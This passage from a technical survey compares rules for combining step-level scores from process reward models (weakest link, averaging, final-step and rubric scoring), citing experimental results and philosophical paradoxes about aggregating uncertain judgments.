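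| RLHFlow-PRM-Mistral-8B | Monte Carlo | 63.9 | 64.2 | 63.4 | 66.6 | 69.4 | 67.5 |
| RLHFlow-PRM-Deepseek-8B | Monte Carlo | 63.1 | 64.9 | 63.5 | 67.5 | 69.3 | 67.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Math-Shepherd | Monte Carlo | 65.4 | 64.3 | 64.9 | 69.3 | 69.5 | 69.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K | Human | 64.7 | 64.9 | 65.6 | 68.6 | 69.4 | 69.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | Monte Carlo and judge | 66.1 | 67.6 | 67.1 | 69.5 | 69.9 | 69.7 |
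| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | Monte Carlo and judge | 68.5 | 69.3 | 69.2 | 70.7 | 70.7 | 70.6 |

The bottom three rows fit the recommendation, since the final-step rule does no better than tie in any of them. With the smaller policy, whether Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B is worth using depends on the rule. A plain majority vote gets 66.2%, slightly more than the final-step rule and clearly less than the product.

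Zhang and colleagues write that the last score did significantly better with Monte Carlo labels across multiple PRMs, but in the averages in the top four rows, it is best in only one of eight comparisons. The product is best in six and the minimum in one.

Much of this is due to a single test, MMLU STEM, which consists of multiple-choice questions. On it, the final-step rule did worse than the product in all eight comparisons. The largest gap was for RLHFlow-PRM-Mistral-8B with the larger policy, where the final-step rule got 67.1% and the product got 83.4%. If only the other six tests are averaged, the final-step rule wins five of the eight comparisons, although two of its leads are smaller than 0.1 points. For the PRM with human labels, the minimum comes first with both policies.

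The results on those six tests lean the way the theory predicts. The reason multiple choice differs is unclear. These PRMs were trained on problems whose answers are numbers or formulas, so they may be less reliable at scoring a last step that names an option. The earlier scores would then contain information that the last one lacks. On a separate group of Chinese tests, some of which are also multiple choice, the final-step rule again won only one of eight comparisons.

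The labels can't be the whole explanation, because the best rule for the same verifier sometimes changed with the policy. With Skywork-PRM-7B, another of the eleven, the final-step rule came first for the smaller policy, at 65.6% against 64.8% for the product. For the larger policy it came last, at 67.7% against 69.2%. With the smaller policy, the two EurusPRM models did worst under the final-step rule, at about 59%, compared with about 63% for the minimum, even though that rule might seem to suit them because they derive their step scores from a model trained only on labels for whole responses.

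Zhang and colleagues also tried a form of averaging. They asked language models to mark each step right or wrong, then selected the solution with the highest proportion of right steps. With QwQ-32B-Preview as the judge, this gave 65.3% for the smaller policy, less than a majority vote. A knockout tournament in which the same judge compared whole solutions in pairs gave 67.6%. One possible reason averaging did worse is that all solutions in which the judge finds no fault tie with a perfect score.

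### Later comparisons

The results for *VersaPRM* are consistent with the label explanation. Zeng and colleagues took a PRM trained on human labels and trained it further on labels from a language-model judge. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct generated 128 solutions to each of about 2,000 questions in 14 subjects. Using the minimum step score worked better overall than using the average or the final step's score, both in best-of-N and in weighted majority voting.

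There are two reasons for caution. The questions were all multiple choice, which seems to put the final-step rule at a disadvantage whatever the labels are. The labels also covered more than correctness, because the judge had instructions to mark a step as bad if it was wrong, hard to verify, off topic or a dead end. A true step that leads nowhere would therefore get a low score, much as it would from a value estimate.

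BiPRM goes against the recommendation. Zhang, Gao and colleagues trained it on Math-Shepherd's Monte Carlo labels but take the minimum of its scores, arguing that a single fatal error should be enough to reject a solution. They chose among 8 to 128 solutions from each of three policies. Their gains over the forward-only verifier show that the minimum can work with scores of this type, but not that it is the best rule, because both verifiers used it. The minimum is also easier to justify if the labels are hard, since a low score then means that hardly any continuation from that step could reach the right answer.

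*Grounding the Score* (2026), whose step scores are meant to judge the steps, offers a little more evidence. A mean that gave later steps more weight did worse there than the geometric mean and the first-error rule, as one would expect if later scores are no more informative than earlier ones.

The differences between rules are small compared with the differences between verifiers. In the Qwen study, replacing Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B with Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B raised the best result for the smaller policy from 64.5% to 67.6%, while changing the rule for either verifier moved the result by at most 1.5 points.

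## The argument for judging a trace by its weakest step

In a proof, one false step leaves the conclusion unsupported, however good the other steps are. The weakest-link rule applies this standard to step scores. The argument for it has four premises:

1. A trace is sound only if every step in it is sound.
2. A low score is a sign that the step is unsound.
3. Nothing later in the trace can repair an unsound step.
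4. The verifier seldom gives a sound step a low score.

If all four hold, one low score is a good reason to reject the whole trace. This supports giving each step a veto, which both the minimum and the product do. The choice between them depends on how small risks add up.

The premise that low scores indicate unsound steps suits correctness scores better than value estimates, which can be high for a wrong step that the model usually fixes later. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) tries to remove this error from Monte Carlo labels. It uses a language model to look for completions that reached the right answer only by revising an earlier step, and corrects for them before computing the label. The other premises cause problems mainly when traces are long.

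### Mistakes that the model corrects

In the short solutions that early PRMs scored, a model that made a mistake usually built on it. Reasoning models, which write long traces before they answer, often stop to check their work. *ReasoningFlow* (Lee, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) mapped how the steps connect in 1,260 traces from five models. The reasoning models among them checked a recent step about 19 times per trace and a finished answer about 6 times. When a check led to an explicit correction, the new statement was more likely to be right than the one it replaced.

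Yang, He and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the First Error*, tested how well three process reward models (PRMs) handle self-corrections. They used two sets of solutions that all reached the right final answer. In one set every step was correct, and in the other the model writing the solution made a mistake and then corrected it.

| PRM | Recognized as correct, no mistakes | Recognized as correct, mistake corrected |
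|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 98% | 88% |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 93% | 59% |
| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B | 79% | 27% |

The drop could come from the step scores, from the way they were combined, or from both. Whether the drop is a fault depends on what the verdict is for. A trace with a corrected mistake does contain an error, but its final argument may still be sound.

Yang and colleagues trained a PRM on labels that continue after the first mistake. A step that builds on the mistake counts as wrong, while a step that fixes it or starts a sound new approach counts as right. When choosing among 64 solutions to each MATH-500 problem, this PRM picked a correct one 81.6% of the time, compared with 77.8% for the best of the other PRMs. Little of that gain seems to come from the later labels. In a smaller comparison on the same solutions, cutting the labels off at the first mistake lowered the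 result only from 79.2% to 78.0%, and adding more solutions to replace the lost labels closed the gap.

The weakest-link rule still fails with these labels, because the original mistake is marked wrong and sets the minimum score. Yang and colleagues used the last step's score instead of the minimum.

*Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* builds correction into the arithmetic. Its verifier gives each step two probabilities: *a*, the chance that the step breaks an argument that was valid until then, and *b*, the chance that it repairs one that was not. If *p* is the probability that the argument was valid before the step, the probability afterwards is

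*p*(1 − *a*) + (1 − *p*)*b*

Suppose step 1 is certainly sound, step 2 has a 90% chance of breaking the argument, step 3 changes nothing, and step 4 has an 80% chance of repairing any damage. The probability that the argument is valid is 1 after step 1, 0.1 after steps 2 and 3, and 0.82 after step 4. The weakest-link rule would give this trace 0.1, the lowest of these values. If no step can repair earlier damage, the probability that the argument is valid is the product of the chances that each step does no damage.

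Setting *b* to zero made the verifier worse in all four of the paper's tests. The loss was only 0.8 percentage points in best-of-N, but 3.3 points in beam search, where the verifier decides which unfinished solutions to continue. This may be because an unfinished solution can still contain a mistake that the model is about to fix.

However, corrections are not always a good sign. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi (2026) studied backtracking in *The Shape of Overthinking*, using 6,000 traces that Qwen3-8B wrote for problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. Isolated repairs early in a trace often accompanied correct reasoning. In traces with wrong answers, the model more often kept backtracking, and the more serious reversals clustered near the end.

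### Steps that the answer does not use

A mistake can also be harmless because nothing depends on it. A model may make an error in one approach, abandon that approach and solve the problem another way. Lee and colleagues, who used a language model to judge which steps were wrong, found that reasoning models do not use most of their erroneous steps to derive the final answer. The weakest-link rule fails a trace if the verifier gives any of these steps a low score.

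A natural objection is that only the steps the answer depends on need to be sound. Suppose the fourth step of trace B, which scored 0.60, belongs to an abandoned approach, and step 5 follows directly from step 3. The lowest score among the steps that matter is then 0.99. If step 5 uses step 4, the lowest score is still 0.60.

To apply this version of the rule, a verifier needs a dependency graph, which links each step to the earlier steps it relies on. Following the links backward from the answer gives the steps that count. Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues (2025), in *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs*, had language models find these links. They defined a step's premises as the smallest set of earlier steps sufficient to verify it. On problems from the MATH dataset, GPT-4o found 90% of the premises, but about 30% of those it listed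 were unnecessary.

A missing link is more dangerous than an unnecessary one, because it can hide a real mistake, while an unnecessary link can bring an abandoned branch back into the verdict. Suppose a faulty step affects the answer only through a chain of three links, and the model finds each link 90% of the time. If its misses are independent, it finds all three 73% of the time, so about a quarter of such mistakes would be left out of the verdict.

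Mukherjee and colleagues also used the links to show the verifier only a step's premises instead of everything before it, to remove distractions. On GSM8K solutions with wrong answers, Llama 3.1 70B then identified 75% of the original mistakes, up from 61%. It also identified 58% of the steps that were valid in themselves but rested on a mistake, up from 12%. The first improvement matters more to the weakest-link rule, which works as long as the original mistake gets a low score. *Graph of Verification* (2025) also checks steps against their premises, but it accepts a trace only if every part of the graph passes, so a mistake in an unused branch can still fail the trace.

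Although an abandoned branch has no bearing on whether the final argument is sound, it can affect whether the model reaches a correct answer. In *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*, Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025) took traces with wrong answers, cut them off after an abandoned branch, and had the model continue eight times from that point. They then deleted the branch and repeated the test. Removing the last abandoned branch raised DeepSeek R1's success rate from 9.7% to 23.8%, and GPT-oss-120B's from 16.5% to 27.3%.

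Feng and colleagues also picked, from 64 traces per problem, the one with the smallest share of steps in abandoned branches. On AIME 2025 this beat a random choice by roughly 5 to 13 percentage points. Counting abandoned branches can therefore help a verifier predict whether the answer is right, although a verifier that judges the final argument can ignore them.

### False alarms in long traces

Because any step can raise a false alarm, the weakest-link rule rejects a larger share of sound traces as the traces get longer. If a verifier has an independent 2% chance of scoring each sound step below the pass mark, only 13% of sound hundred-step traces pass.

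A rate of 2% is realistic. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* reports that its own 7-billion-parameter verifier flagged no steps in 86.1% of sound solutions to the olympiad problems in ProcessBench. ProcessBench solutions average 7.2 steps, according to the BiPRM paper by Zhang and colleagues, so this works out to about 2% of steps being wrongly flagged.

Methods that catch more mistakes can also raise more false alarms. When Mukherjee and colleagues showed GPT-4o only the premises of each step, the share of steps it misjudged in MATH solutions with right answers rose from 1.4% to 8.2%. If those errors were independent false alarms, a sound twenty-step trace's chance of passing would fall from 75% to 18%. False alarms probably cluster in certain traces, which would let more of the others pass, but they are still a serious problem for reasoning models because their traces are so long. In Lee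 and colleagues' data, QwQ-32B's traces for AIME problems averaged 456 segments. If only a quarter of these were inferences that needed checking, a 2% rate of independent false alarms would let only 10% of sound traces pass.

The minimum also favors short traces when there is no pass mark. Suppose two traces are equally sound, one with five steps and one with twenty, and all 25 scores vary by chance in the same way. The lowest score is equally likely to belong to any step, so there is an 80% chance that it is in the longer trace. Best-of-N selection by the minimum would therefore pick the shorter trace 80% of the time.

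The table applies several possible corrections to a sound trace of a hundred steps, again assuming an independent 2% false-alarm rate. The figures are calculated from that assumption and are not experimental results.

| Correction | Chance of passing | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13% | |
| Fail the trace only if at least two steps are flagged | 40% | One flagged error no longer fails a trace by itself |
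| Count only the steps the answer depends on, here 30 | 55% | Missing links can hide errors |
| Lower the pass mark until 90% of sound traces pass | 90% | More unsound steps score above the mark |
| Have a second verifier recheck each flagged step | 96% | Both verifiers have to catch an error |

The 96% figure that makes rechecking look best assumes that the second verifier's false alarms are unrelated to the first's. Two language models may well wrongly flag the same unusual but valid step. If the second verifier repeated half of the first's false alarms, only 37% of sound traces would pass.

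Lowering the pass mark lets more unsound steps through, and how many more depends on how well the verifier separates them from sound ones. Suppose the scores of sound and unsound steps form two bell curves of equal width, with averages three standard deviations apart. For five-step traces, a mark that passes 90% of sound traces flags 83% of unsound steps. For hundred-step traces, passing the same share of sound traces requires a mark so low that it flags only 47% of unsound steps. Adjusting the mark for length therefore keeps the rule from rejecting large numbers of sound long traces, but the rule also misses more of the errors in long traces.

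### The lottery and the preface

Even when the scores are perfectly accurate, the weakest-link rule can accept a trace that probably contains an error. With a pass mark of 0.95, it accepts trace C, whose twenty steps each score exactly 0.95. If errors are independent, the whole trace has only a 0.36 chance of being sound.

Philosophers know this problem from two paradoxes. In the lottery paradox, which Henry Kyburg described around 1960, a fair lottery has 1,000 tickets and exactly one winner. Each ticket has a 99.9% chance of losing, so it seems reasonable to believe that ticket 1 will lose, ticket 2 will lose, and so on. Together these beliefs imply that no ticket will win, which is false. In David Makinson's preface paradox, from 1965, an author believes every statement in a book but writes in the preface that it surely contains mistakes, since long books nearly always do.

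A reasoning trace is usually more like the book than the lottery, because its steps could all be true together. In a lottery version of trace C, exactly one of the twenty steps would be wrong, and each would be equally likely to be the wrong one. Each step would still have a 95% chance of being correct, but the trace would certainly be unsound.

The lottery produces a contradiction only if it is reasonable to accept any claim that is likely enough and to accept the combination of any claims one has accepted. Kyburg gave up the rule about combinations. For a verifier, this would mean that it could accept every step without having to accept the trace. Most philosophers who work with probabilities instead give up the rule about likely claims. A verifier that followed them would combine the step scores and apply a pass mark only to the result.

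A verifier could also keep testing each step but raise the pass mark as traces get longer. If each of twenty steps has at least a 99.75% chance of being correct, the whole trace has at least a 95% chance, however the errors are related. For a hundred steps, each one needs at least 99.95% for the same guarantee. This conflicts with the correction for false alarms, which lowers the pass mark for long traces so that the verifier rejects fewer of them by mistake.

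The philosopher John Pollock defended a weakest-link principle, on which the conclusion of a deductive argument is as well supported as its least supported premise. He pointed out that people routinely draw conclusions from many premises without working out how the risks combine. If support behaved like probability, a long deductive argument could fail to justify its conclusion even when every premise was well justified and every inference valid. Pollock concluded that degrees of justification are not probabilities. He treated the lottery paradox separately, arguing that the reasons for expecting each ticket to lose conflict with the known fact that one will win, so they defeat one another and none of the conclusions is justified.

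One objection is that this principle treats a conclusion with twenty doubtful premises the same as a conclusion with one. Someone who used it to set odds on trace C would offer 19 to 1 on a claim with a 36% chance of being true. Pollock could answer that degrees of justification are not meant for setting odds. That answer doesn't help someone using a verifier, who needs to know how often accepted traces are unsound.

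Pollock also held that when separate arguments support the same conclusion, the conclusion is only as strong as the best one. This is more lenient than taking the minimum of a whole trace. If a model solves a problem twice in one trace, and the weakest steps of the two solutions score 0.60 and 0.90, Pollock's approach gives the answer 0.90, while the ordinary weakest-link rule gives the trace 0.60. Critics object that two independent routes to an answer should support it more than either does alone.

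### Learning the scores from outcomes

*The Weakest Link Tells It All* uses the principle to train a verifier rather than to combine existing scores. Its method, learnable credit assignment (LCA), requires only labels for whether each training trace reached the right answer. A wrong answer doesn't reveal which step was at fault, so LCA assumes that a trace fails if and only if it contains at least one error, and that an error, once made, stays in the argument.

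After each step, the verifier estimates the probability that the trace so far contains an error. The method combines these estimates into a prediction for the whole trace, compares that prediction with the actual outcome, and adjusts the verifier. Statisticians call this kind of problem multiple instance learning. A typical example is training a program to find tumors in medical images when the labels record only whether an image contains one.

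The most direct way to apply the weakest-link principle is to use the highest error estimate as the prediction, but this failed. The verifier learned to give every step except the last an error estimate near zero, which made it an outcome reward model. The estimate after the last step draws on the whole trace, so the verifier could predict the outcome with that estimate alone, without locating the error.

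LCA therefore uses a weighted average in which higher error estimates get more weight. If *p*ₜ is the estimate after step *t*, its weight is

*w*ₜ = exp(*p*ₜ / α) / (exp(*p*₁ / α) + … + exp(*p*ₖ / α))

and the prediction for the trace is *w*₁*p*₁ + … + *w*ₖ*p*ₖ. The setting α, called the temperature, controls how much the highest estimates dominate. As it approaches zero, the result approaches the maximum, and as it grows, the result approaches the ordinary average.

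For example, subtracting the flamingo trace's step scores from 1 gives error estimates of 0.01, 0.77, 0.32 and 0.06, with a maximum of 0.77 and an average of 0.29. The weighted average is 0.76 at a temperature of 0.1, but 0.39 at a temperature of 1. At a temperature of 1, no step can get more than about 2.7 times the weight of another, because the estimates lie between 0 and 1.

The paper's theorems show that, under the method's assumptions, the training objective has its best value when the verifier labels every step correctly. They require a sufficiently small temperature, but the paper's main experiments used a temperature of 1. The theorems also assume a limit on how much more often a sound beginning can occur in failed traces than in successful ones. Without such a limit, every attempt that starts with a certain sound step could fail, and the verifier would have no way to learn from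 the outcomes that the step was sound.

The main experiments trained LCA on the Math-Shepherd solutions, using only whether their final answers were correct. With a 7-billion-parameter model, LCA scored 40.2 for finding the first error in ProcessBench. The best competing method, PQM, scored 38.1 and also needs an estimate of where the first error is. LCA did better on the two easier sets of problems, and PQM did better on the two harder ones. LCA's lead is slightly overstated because its temperature was chosen on one of the four sets, although three of the other methods had a pass mark tuned on the same set. With a 3-billion-parameter model, LCA led the next-best method by more, 37.6 to 30.9.

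LCA did much better in a second experiment, scoring 64.3 with a different model and solutions from PRM800K. Each label recorded whether the solution contained any error, rather than whether its answer was right, so it matched the weakest-link assumption exactly. The best temperature was 0.2, and the result was close to that of a verifier trained on a label for every step. To imitate right answers reached by bad reasoning, the researchers replaced 20% of the sound solutions with flawed ones but kept the "sound" labels. The score fell only to 62.0, so this kind of mislabeling alone probably doesn't explain why LCA did so much worse in the main experiments.

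LCA treats errors as permanent, so it doesn't directly apply to traces in which a model corrects itself. The paper proposes removing whatever the model has retracted and scoring the remaining argument, but doesn't test this. The approach would require a reliable way to tell which steps a correction cancels and which later steps relied on them.

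## The arguments for averaging and for judging by the final step

The statistical argument for averaging is that independent errors in the step scores tend to cancel, so the typical error of the average shrinks with the square root of the number of steps. Suppose every step of a sound trace deserves a score of 0.80, and the verifier's scores vary around that with a standard deviation of about 0.10, independently from step to step. In a twenty-step trace, the average will typically be off by only 0.02, while the lowest score will typically be about 0.61, which is 0.19 too low.

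Averaging also limits the effect of a single wrong score. If the verifier scores one of twenty steps 0.5 too low, the average falls by only 0.025, while the minimum can fall by the full 0.5. *VeriGate* (2026) objects to combining step scores at all, because one biased score can distort the verdict on the whole trace.

The errors have to be independent, though. A verifier that is biased against an unusual notation will mark down every step that uses it, and averaging can't correct that. If the errors of any two steps have a correlation of 0.3, the typical error of the average stays above 0.05 no matter how long the trace is.

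### Concentrated and spread-out faults

Averaging shrinks the effect of a real mistake faster than it shrinks the noise. Suppose one step in the same trace is faulty and deserves a score of 0.30 instead of 0.80.

| Steps | Drop in the average from the faulty step | Typical error of the average | Typical lowest score, sound trace | Typical lowest score, one faulty step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.100 | 0.045 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
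| 20 | 0.025 | 0.022 | 0.61 | 0.30 |
| 100 | 0.005 | 0.010 | 0.55 | 0.30 |

In a trace of a hundred steps, noise hides the single faulty step in the average, but the step still shows clearly in the minimum. A fault spread over the whole trace is easier to detect in the average. If every one of the hundred steps scores 0.05 lower than it should, the average drops by five times its typical error. The minimum also drops by 0.05, but it normally varies by about that much.

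Averaging therefore suits qualities that are a matter of degree and build up over many steps, such as clarity or progress on a long task. *Reinforcing Agentic Creativity in Scientific Ideation with Night Science* (2026) trains models to come up with research ideas in up to five actions. Each action gets a score from −1 to 1 for how well it explores and what it contributes, including novelty and feasibility. One unoriginal action doesn't make the final idea worthless, so a veto would be inappropriate. The method always divides the total by five and counts missing actions as −1, so three actions scoring 0.5 each give −0.1 instead of 0.5. This discourages stopping early, but it also means even a poor extra action can never lower the reward.

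Qiu and colleagues average step scores when they train data-analysis agents, which often learn what is in a file by making mistakes. An agent may guess a column name, get an error message and then look up the right one. Their verifier gives 1 to a sound step, 0.5 to a correctable error like this one and 0 to an irrecoverable error. A ten-step trace with one wrong guess averages 0.95, while the weakest-link rule would give it 0.5.

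### The ReasonEval comparison

In *Evaluating Mathematical Reasoning Beyond Accuracy*, Xia, Li and colleagues (2024) introduced ReasonEval, a family of verifiers that give each step two scores. Validity is the probability that the step is correct, and redundancy is the probability that it is correct but contributes nothing. In an early experiment on the combining rules, they scored a whole solution by its lowest validity and highest redundancy, and compared these with the mean of each score.

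The validity test had 159 solutions, all with the right final answer, but 83 of them contained a mistake. The redundancy test had 300 solutions, and half of them had a redundant step. The table gives the average AUC of seven verifiers. AUC is the percentage of the time that a verifier correctly ranks a faulty solution against a sound one. Guessing would give 50.

| Question about the solution | Lowest or highest score | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
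|---|---|---|---|
| Does it contain a mistake? | 87.6 | 81.6 | 82.6 |
| Does it contain a redundant step? | 63.7 | 64.8 | 65.1 |

Xia and colleagues concluded that the minimum was better for validity by a large margin, but the first row seems to contain copying errors. For all seven verifiers, the figures for the minimum are identical to the paper's results for a different task, finding the faulty step. In the paper's main results, judging whole solutions by the minimum scores 85.0 on average, which halves the lead over the geometric mean to 2.4 points. The figures for the arithmetic mean are identical to results for another definition of validity, so they may not measure averaging. The minimum probably was better for validity, but by less than the paper reports.

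For redundancy, both means did slightly better with every verifier. Xia and colleagues suggest that the redundancy scores were less accurate and that averaging reduced the noise. The test's design supports this explanation, because the task was only to detect whether a solution contained *any* redundant step, and the highest score would be the natural choice for that if the scores were accurate. Xia and colleagues still kept the minimum and maximum, partly because they expected verifiers to improve.

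The BiPRM paper by Zhang and colleagues made a similar choice. It used the minimum, on the grounds that a chain of reasoning is only as strong as its weakest step, even though the mean did slightly better in its best-of-N tests. The maximum did poorly. But best-of-N tests measure whether the final answer is right, not whether the proof is valid, so the test results and the weakest-step argument concern different goals.

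### Repairing the average

Suppose trace D has nineteen steps that score 0.95 and one fatal step that scores 0.05, while trace E has twenty sound steps that each score 0.90. The average ranks D above E, and would do so at any length above eighteen steps if D still had only one fatal step. Three repairs correctly rank E above D.

| Rule | D (one fatal step) | E (all sound) |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 0.905 | 0.900 |
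| Geometric mean | 0.820 | 0.900 |
| Arithmetic mean, but 0 if any step scores below 0.30 | 0 | 0.900 |
| Arithmetic mean, with the fatal step counted five times | 0.763 | 0.900 |

The geometric mean only postpones the problem, because D overtakes E again at 55 steps if both traces grow in the same way. Programs also tend to add a small constant to each score so that a zero doesn't cause an error, which weakens the veto further. In *Grounding the Score*, Wang and colleagues add one millionth when they combine checks of a solution's claims about an image. If one claim has no support and the rest have perfect support, the result is 0.06 for five claims but 0.50 for twenty. Even so, in their best-of-N tests with three solution-writing models, the geometric mean did better than the share of steps judged correct by 0.7 to 1.0 percentage points.

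Requiring every step to meet a minimum score rejects traces with a fatal step, and averaging then ranks the rest. Because the minimum only has to catch fatal steps, it can be much lower than an ordinary pass mark, so it wrongly rejects fewer traces. However, it fails if the verifier gives a fatal step only a moderately low score. If the bad step in D scored 0.35, the trace would meet the minimum and average 0.92.

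Weighting steps by importance works only if someone knows in advance which steps are important. In a proof, the conclusion fails if any step it depends on fails, so there is no good reason to weight those steps differently. Wang and colleagues got weak results from a mean that gave later steps more weight, which suggests that position is a poor substitute for importance.

### What the last score can take into account

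The final-step rule relies on the fact that a language-model verifier usually has the whole trace in its input when it scores the last step. As with value estimates, if the last score is accurate, the earlier scores add no information. The argument assumes that the last score reflects the earlier steps and that the user cares mainly about the answer.

Whether the first premise holds depends on how the verifier was trained. It seems to fail for the verifier in the flamingo example, whose training labels stopped at the first mistake. A verifier that learns to predict final answers, like the one in *The Weakest Link Tells It All* that turned into an outcome reward model, is more likely to reflect an earlier error in its scores for later steps.

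*Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling* (2025) argues from theory and experiments that the risk of error in step-by-step scoring grows with the length of the trace, which favors a single judgment at the end. But that judgment also gets harder as the trace grows. In *SeekJudge*, Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested a model that judges whether agents have completed tasks on a computer. The input always included the decisive screenshot, but the judge became less accurate as they added other screenshots from the same attempt. Adding the same amount of meaningless images did not reduce accuracy, so the cause was the competing evidence and not the length of the input alone.

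One objection to the second premise is that the verifier ends up judging outcomes. Even a perfect predictor of right answers would accept every trace that reaches the right answer through bad reasoning. Xia and colleagues used a ReasonEval verifier to estimate how often ten math models of the time did this. As accuracy rose, the share of right-answer solutions with a faulty step fell at first and then leveled off at around 20%. WizardMath-7B-V1.1 solved 31.0% of the problems and the older WizardMath-70B only 18.7%, but their shares were similar, at 16.7% and 16.5%.

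More recent figures show that a response's final answer is an unreliable guide to whether its individual steps are correct. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that 18.2% of steps in responses with right answers were wrong, and 49.9% of steps in responses with wrong answers were correct.

### Finding an answer and certifying the reasoning

How serious this objection is depends on the purpose. A lucky mistake that leads to the right answer is a problem for someone who wants to publish a proof, teach from a solution or reuse its method, but not for someone who only wants the most likely answer.

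| Purpose | Final-step rule | Averaging rule |
|---|---|---|
| Find the answer most likely to be right | Suits scores trained to predict the answer | Can help if the step scores are noisy |
| Certify that every step is sound | Works only if the last score judges all the steps so far | Unsuitable, because good steps can hide a fatal one |
| Compare the quality of traces already known to be sound | Ignores differences between the earlier steps unless the last score covers them | Suits faults that build up over many steps |

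The final-step rule can certify reasoning when the labels cover all the steps so far, as those of Uesato and colleagues do, so what the last score predicts matters more than its position.

The ReasonEval validity test measures certification, because every solution in it has the right answer. A Mistral-7B verifier trained on Math-Shepherd's Monte Carlo labels got an AUC of 77.3, while ReasonEval's version of the same model, trained on human step labels, got 85.1. Monte Carlo labels record whether the right answer can still be reached from a step, which is little help when every solution reaches it. That could explain the gap, but so could noise in the labels, which Xia and colleagues blame.

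Qiu and colleagues try to serve both purposes with one number. Since they know the right answers during training, they replace the last step's score with 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. They average all the step scores, then average the result with that same 1 or 0 to get the reward. A flawless five-step trace gets 1.0. One that reaches the right answer despite an irrecoverable mistake gets 0.9, and one with four good steps and a wrong answer gets 0.4. The reward distinguishes sound reasoning from luck, but it depends much more on the answer.

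### Scoring the finished trace against a rubric

Another option is to skip the step scores and judge the completed trace as a whole. The simplest way is to ask a model for one overall score, but *AutoRubric* (2025) argues that such a score is too ambiguous to be reliable. It instead makes a checklist of the steps that several correct solutions to a problem share, and scores a new solution by the fraction of items it satisfies. This checklist can miss errors that none of its items covers and penalize valid solutions that take an unusual route.

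*Correct Is Not Enough* (2026) uses more general criteria. For mathematics, a model rates the solution's understanding of the problem, strategy, coherence, calculations and support for the answer, to avoid giving high scores to solutions that are merely lucky or well written. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) reports that a rubric model was better than a PRM or a yes-or-no verifier at detecting right answers with flawed reasoning. The paper tested only one PRM, so the result may not hold for others.

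Han, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-TRACE*, apply a rubric to agents that fix problems in software. Such agents usually get a reward only if their finished code passes the project's tests. Han and colleagues give three reasons why this isn't enough:

- The reward treats all passing attempts alike, whether the agent found the fault quickly or wandered around the code first.
- It doesn't discourage unnecessary steps, so attempts can get longer during training.
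- Tests can be unreliable or incomplete, so a wrong fix may pass.

For each problem, one model writes a rubric. It specifies which files and functions the agent should work on, what kind of change it should make, how it should go about the task (without repeating fruitless tests, for example) and how many steps are reasonable. Each criterion *k* has a weight *w*ₖ. A second model reads the finished attempt and judges how well it meets each criterion, as a number *q*ₖ from 0 to 1. The score is

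*S* = *w*₁*q*₁ + *w*₂*q*₂ + … + *w*ₖ*q*ₖ

Han and colleagues score the whole attempt mainly because their training data consists of comparisons between pairs of complete attempts, with no human labels for single steps. Some criteria, such as the limit on the number of steps, also make no sense for a single step.

The rubric score is still a weighted average, but over criteria instead of steps. If making the right kind of change has a weight of 0.3, an attempt that fails only that criterion still gets 0.7. An advantage over averaging steps is that the number of criteria doesn't grow with the trace, so a failed criterion lowers the score as much in a long attempt as in a short one.

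Failing the tests acts as the veto that the average lacks. The final reward is (1 − γ)*S* for an attempt that fails the tests and γ + (1 − γ)*S* for one that passes, where γ is a setting between 0.5 and 1. With γ = 0.7, failing attempts get between 0 and 0.3, and passing ones between 0.7 and 1. A failing attempt can therefore never score above a passing one, however good its rubric score. This works like the floor in the repaired average, but the requirement is passing the tests instead of reaching a minimum step score.

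On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues, a 30-billion-parameter model trained with this reward resolved 63.5%, compared with 61.1% when the reward used only the tests. It resolved 12 more issues and used about 10% less text per issue. A 4-billion-parameter model improved from 36.2% to 38.9%. These results support adding a rubric to the tests, but they don't show that scoring the whole attempt is better than combining step scores, because Han and colleagues did not try the latter.

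Whole-trace scores also have a drawback in training, since every step in a response gets the same reward. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* uses its figures on right and wrong steps to argue against this, and splits the rubric into separate rewards for each step.

### Learning the combination from data

A model can also learn how to combine the scores, as *SeekJudge* does for part of its verdict. Its judge rates each attempt from 0 to 100 on seven dimensions, including how much of the task the agent completed, how redundant its path was, and how reliable the evidence for success and for failure is. A regressor made of many small decision trees turns these ratings into one score. Unlike a weighted average, it can learn conditional rules, such as giving apparent progress little weight when the evidence is weak.

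The judge puts each step in one of nine classes, each with a value that people have set. The verdict is twice the ordinary average of these values plus the regressor's output, which is a learned combination of judgments about the whole attempt.

Agents trained with this reward succeeded on 29.8% of new tasks, averaged over six settings, compared with 26.5% for agents trained with the benchmark's own programmed checks. The 3.3-point difference is almost three times its standard error. Wan and colleagues do not report results with a fixed formula in place of the regressor, so it is unclear how much the learned combination contributed.

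*The Weakest Link Tells It All* calls its way of assigning credit to steps learnable, but its verifier learns only the error estimates, which a fixed formula then combines. Neither paper compares a learned combination of step scores with the minimum, product, mean and last score of the same steps.

Such a comparison would take fairly little work. A developer could record each trace's length and its lowest, average and last scores, then fit a simple model to a few thousand labeled traces. The choice of labels would matter more than the choice of model. If the labels recorded only whether the answer was right, the same objection would apply to the fitted rule as to the final-step rule. The fitted rule might also need refitting for each policy, as the Qwen study's results for fixed rules suggest.

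## Several verifiers and several steps: the doctrinal paradox

Three judges are deciding a breach-of-contract case. The defendant is liable only if the contract forbade an action and the defendant took that action. The first judge believes both conditions hold. The second believes that the contract forbade the action but that the defendant never took it. The third believes that the defendant took it but that the contract allowed it. Each condition therefore has a majority of judges behind it, yet a majority also finds that the defendant is not liable.

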